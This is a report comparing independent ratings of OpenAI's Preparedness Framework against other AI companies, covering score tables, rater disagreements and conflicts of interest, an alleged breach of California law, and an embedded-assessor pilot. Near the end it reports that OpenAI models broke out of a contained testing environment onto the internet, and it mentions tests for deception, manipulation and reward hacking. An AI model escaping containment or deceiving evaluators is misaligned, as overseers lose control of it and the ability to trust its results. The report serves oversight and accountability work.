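Stein-Perlman commented on the Beta on 18 December 2023, the day it came out. He liked the frequent testing, the rules set in advance and the board's power to overrule management, and he called it a good day for AI safety. The next day he mostly took back the praise. He now thought the thresholds were so high that a model could plausibly kill everyone without reaching the critical level in any category, which he considered a fatal flaw if true. He also noticed that the deployment rules seemed to cover only external releases. He added that even an excellent framework might not stop a dangerous release if OpenAI had to share its models with Microsoft and Microsoft could release them.

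By April 2025 he thought OpenAI had a clearer idea of how tests and safeguards fit together. It had also filled a gap he had pointed out by covering misaligned models used inside the company. He still worried about the thresholds. In biology, for example, a model is rated High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether that means one novice in ten thousand or all of them. He thought the safeguards standard, to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, had almost no content.

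Stein-Perlman disagreed with SaferAI about several of the changes. He welcomed the marginal risk clause, which SaferAI counted against OpenAI, because a company that has promised to announce when it lowers its safeguards may find it easier to admit that they are inadequate. He did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but thought a public promise with supporting information was better than none. He also had much less faith in OpenAI's internal checks, for which SaferAI gave some of its highest marks. He advised readers to assume that OpenAI does whatever its leaders want, and did not expect the Safety Advisory Group or the board to object successfully.

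SaferAI and Stein-Perlman differed most sharply over the promises that OpenAI dropped. SaferAI lowered OpenAI's score for no longer emphasising the search for unknown unknowns. Stein-Perlman was glad that OpenAI dropped this promise, because he thought it had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. He wrote that OpenAI had also ignored its promises to have independent third parties audit its test results and to test models fine-tuned for misuse (Adler criticised the removal of the second promise). He called the new wording on outside review "weaker but more honest". His post gave little evidence for these accusations, and OpenAI may have done work that it never published. But if he is right, dropping those promises weakened the written framework and changed very little about how OpenAI tested its models.

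## How OpenAI compared with other companies, and why the rankings differ

In July 2025 OpenAI came second in SaferAI's ratings and third on AI Lab Watch. Both raters put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, and Meta and xAI behind it. They disagreed about Google DeepMind: AI Lab Watch placed it a little above OpenAI, and SaferAI placed it 13 points below.

The table gives SaferAI's scores as TIME reported them in July 2025, the revised scores that Stelling and colleagues published in March 2026, and AI Lab Watch's scores for 13 July 2025. The last column has the overall grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which covers more subjects than SaferAI or AI Lab Watch.

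| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | SaferAI, revised | AI Lab Watch | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | 27% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 17% | C |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | 5% | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | 21% | C- |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | 3% | D |

xAI's drop to 16% may be more than a correction, because the company replaced its framework in August 2025 and SaferAI marked it down for turning several firm commitments into things it "may" do. The revised ratings cover twelve companies, and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, comes third with 24%.

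The raters use different scales, so OpenAI's 33% and 17% don't contradict each other. The gaps between companies are more informative. OpenAI's written commitments score almost the same as Anthropic's. OpenAI scores higher on risk identification and risk analysis, and Anthropic makes up the difference mostly on governance. But on AI Lab Watch, which rates what companies are publicly known to do, Anthropic leads by ten points, of which 4.3 come from safety research and 3.2 from risk assessment.

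### The disagreement over Google DeepMind

SaferAI scored OpenAI above Google DeepMind in all four of its dimensions, so OpenAI would rank higher however the dimensions were weighted. Governance accounts for 6 points of the 13-point gap. OpenAI describes its Safety Advisory Group and the board committee above it, while Google refers to an "appropriate governance function". An earlier version of Google's framework had named three internal councils.

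Stelling and colleagues also blame Google's discretionary language, but their example can't explain the 20% that SaferAI gave Google in July 2025. They cite Google's statement that its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) "may be updated if deemed necessary", which Google introduced in September 2025. Google had previously said that it *would* update them. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, did make the same general complaint at the time of the July score, telling TIME that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

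Campos also called Google's release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure". SaferAI's 2025 method covers only companies' frameworks, not their conduct, so he could not count the release in Google's rating.

Stein-Perlman could count both the research and the missing information. The last column below shows the difference between the two companies' marks, multiplied by the category's weight.

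| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Google's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 32% | -0.81 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.26 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 37% | 2.66 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 4% | 5% | -0.12 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Sharing risk information | 8% | 13% | 32% | -1.52 |
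| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.56 |
| **Total** | 100% | | | **3.63** |

Google's advantages in research and planning add up to more than its whole lead over OpenAI. OpenAI did better in risk assessment, the heaviest category, and much better in information sharing. The order is also fairly sensitive to the weights. Moving ten percentage points of weight from research to information sharing would have put OpenAI narrowly ahead. By the time Stein-Perlman stopped updating the site in September 2025, Google's lead had shrunk to about 2.1 points, assuming no change in the weights or in the two categories without later scores.

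So the two raters mostly agree about Google. Both think it does good research, and they give that research very different weight.

The two raters disagreed more about Meta. SaferAI gave it credit for publishing threat scenarios and making detailed commitments to monitor its models after release. Stein-Perlman gave it 1% for risk assessment and zero for misuse prevention, security, information sharing and planning.

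### How OpenAI moved into second place

TIME reported that OpenAI had overtaken Google since SaferAI's first ratings in October 2024. The change in rank is limited evidence that OpenAI improved, because Google's score had fallen. OpenAI gained at most eight points, and possibly none, because TIME named xAI and Meta as the most improved companies and Meta gained only eight.

Google may have lost points mainly because SaferAI had stopped counting research papers and system cards. That change would hurt companies with strong research more than those with strong frameworks.

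A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the reports "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". This is true, and SaferAI left some efforts out deliberately. But the objection is a weaker reply to the criticism that Google's commitments are vague, a problem Google could fix by rewriting them.

TIME's article has no reply from OpenAI. The closest thing to one is OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and with independent testers, including METR and Apollo Research, and that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. In its framework, OpenAI promises outside testing only when it considers it warranted and feasible, and SaferAI gave the company 25% for letting third parties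 replicate its evaluations. If OpenAI's answers are accurate, the outside testing of o3 went further than OpenAI had promised in its framework.

### The median and the peer ceiling

OpenAI scored 33% in SaferAI's ratings, well above the median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best mark any company received on each criterion would have scored 51%, which they call the peer ceiling. Of the 18 points between OpenAI and that ceiling, 10 are in governance.

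Many of the best marks went to companies that don't build the most advanced models. NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills, which OpenAI dropped in version 2. Naver, a South Korean company, promises to test its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, and scores 90% for evaluation frequency. Microsoft scores 50% for internal audit. OpenAI scores zero on both measures. It could copy all of these practices. But Stelling and colleagues caution that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out.

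The 51% is probably too low. It is the average of the ceilings for four dimensions, and the ceiling for risk analysis is 28%, the same as OpenAI's score. The risk analysis ceiling should be higher, because other companies beat OpenAI on at least two criteria in that dimension. G42 scored 90% for its security thresholds, compared with OpenAI's 10%, and Google scored 50% for showing that its safeguards keep risk within tolerance, compared with OpenAI's 25%. The researchers seem to have used the best company's total by mistake. Correcting for these two criteria alone would raise the overall ceiling to about 52.5%.

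### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies on six subjects, including safety frameworks, current harms and "existential safety" (preparation for controlling superintelligent AI). In July 2025 the panel's six members used public material and any extra information the companies chose to provide.

The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a D+ in December 2024 and a C in July 2025. Its *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) raised the grade to a C+ in December 2025, with a score of 2.31 on a scale where an A is 4.0, compared with 2.67 for Anthropic and 2.08 for Google DeepMind. By July 2026 OpenAI was back to a C, level with Google, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. OpenAI still led on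 risk assessment in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) because it used a broader set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers.

Both 2025 editions put OpenAI above Google, as SaferAI did. The institute made this result the headline of Hardin (2025), *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. In July 2025 it credited OpenAI with a stronger approach to risk management in its framework, with testing models before adding safeguards, and with being the only company to publish its whistleblowing policy. SaferAI, however, gave OpenAI 25% for its speak-up culture, because the framework does not promise that people who report problems will be protected from retaliation.

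The index is only a partial check on SaferAI's ratings because many of its criteria for frameworks are nearly the same as SaferAI's. Agreement on frameworks therefore shouldn't count as two separate findings. The index's grades for other subjects are better evidence. On existential safety, no company got higher than a D in July 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported Ds and Fs again that December. Those grades are consistent with Stein-Perlman's very low marks for scheming and security.

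### A study that found no guarantees

A framework can rank second without committing the company to anything. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) concluded that version 2 makes no binding commitments. They used a method from the study of how objects shape what people do with them, in which a speed bump discourages speeding and a locked gate refuses entry. They coded passages of the framework by whether they allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse an action by each of three parties: OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee.

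They found that OpenAI requests evaluations of some risks but does not require any. The chief executive appoints the advisory group's members and controls the resources for testing. The board can reverse a decision but is not obliged to.

The researchers also compared the framework with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks in the academic literature. They coded version 2 as requesting some evaluation for three kinds, requesting some research for another three, and only allowing evaluation for the other 18, which include fraud, privacy and environmental harm. This counts less against OpenAI because it wrote the framework for severe harms and handles many other risks elsewhere. The researchers list tests for bias, hallucinations and other problems that OpenAI ran on o3 and o4-mini.

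Their claim that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with medium capability is weaker still. They infer it from OpenAI's removal of the low and medium levels, but OpenAI released their example, o1, under the Beta, which already allowed the release of models rated medium. They also write that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-leads the board's safety committee, citing the 2024 announcement of the committee's creation. He left the committee in September of that year.

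The paper's central finding is right, but it would apply to almost any voluntary policy. The paper argues partly that OpenAI's framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which is equally true of Anthropic's. The paper examines only OpenAI, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's framework is less binding than its rivals' frameworks.

SaferAI's ranking of OpenAI in second place is compatible with all this. SaferAI gives partial credit for describing a good practice, while Coggins and colleagues assess whether anyone has to follow it. They agree that the main weakness is that OpenAI's leaders can bypass the advisory group. They mainly disagree about how much credit OpenAI deserves for having the group on paper, since SaferAI gave OpenAI one of its highest marks for this.

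### How independent the raters are

SaferAI helped write G42's framework and then scored it, using criteria from a paper led by SaferAI's founder. G42 ranked third of twelve companies, ahead of Meta and Google, and had the highest mark of any company for its management risk committee and its external audits.

Stelling and colleagues disclose this conflict in two footnotes and publish their reasoning for each mark, so readers can check whether they were generous. It would still have been better to leave G42 out of the ranking or have someone else grade it. The conflict has little effect on OpenAI's result, which is nine points higher than G42's. Without G42, the median would still be 18%, but the peer ceiling would be lower because it includes G42's best marks.

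The Future of Life Institute campaigns for safer AI, so it has its own position in the debate over the companies it grades. According to *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns*, a July 2025 news article, an "unconditional" donation from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin lets it operate independently. A separate problem is that companies can choose whether to answer its survey. Five of the eight answered for the December 2025 edition.

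When Stein-Perlman launched his project, he said it was unfunded, so he had no obvious financial reason to favour a company. But he also had no panel to correct him. Coggins and colleagues declared no funding or competing interests, although one of them, Jenny Davis, had developed the method that the paper set out to demonstrate.

All these raters worry about severe harm from AI and rely on much of the same public information, so they could easily share mistakes that comparing their rankings would not reveal.

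### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times that year. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had promised in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to place each new model in a risk tier from one to three for dangers such as cyber offence and loss of control. OpenAI then released the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra, but none of their system cards mentioned the tiers.

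OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit the law.

This answer is plausible for cyber offence, since OpenAI had tested Astra under version 2 and publicly rated it Critical. It is much less convincing for loss of control, which is not a tracked category in version 2. Loss of control was already a practical concern by then, as OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models broke out of a contained testing environment and got onto the internet.

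Anyone can check whether a system card gives a tier, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assessed loss of control without publishing the result or never assessed it. SaferAI's method would give OpenAI credit for the promise in either case. Stein-Perlman's method might have lowered OpenAI's score for the missing results, but he had stopped updating his scores a year earlier.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

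On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the AI research group Transluce, explains that one of them will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce wants to know how well these tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

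This could fill a large gap in the ratings. Someone who can examine the tests from inside can judge how well they work. SaferAI's method can't do that, and Stein-Perlman could do it only from what OpenAI published.

How much the assessors will see is in dispute. In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research, another of the four, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without prior approval.

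OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and OpenAI has a process for giving them statements about things they learn informally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and their planned work but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge.

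The critics are right about the pledge, since employees can normally talk to colleagues without permission. Still, the programme goes further than an outside test of a finished model. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June, OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual safeguards and access to the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post before it was published. SaferAI had given all twelve companies a zero on whether they commit not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.
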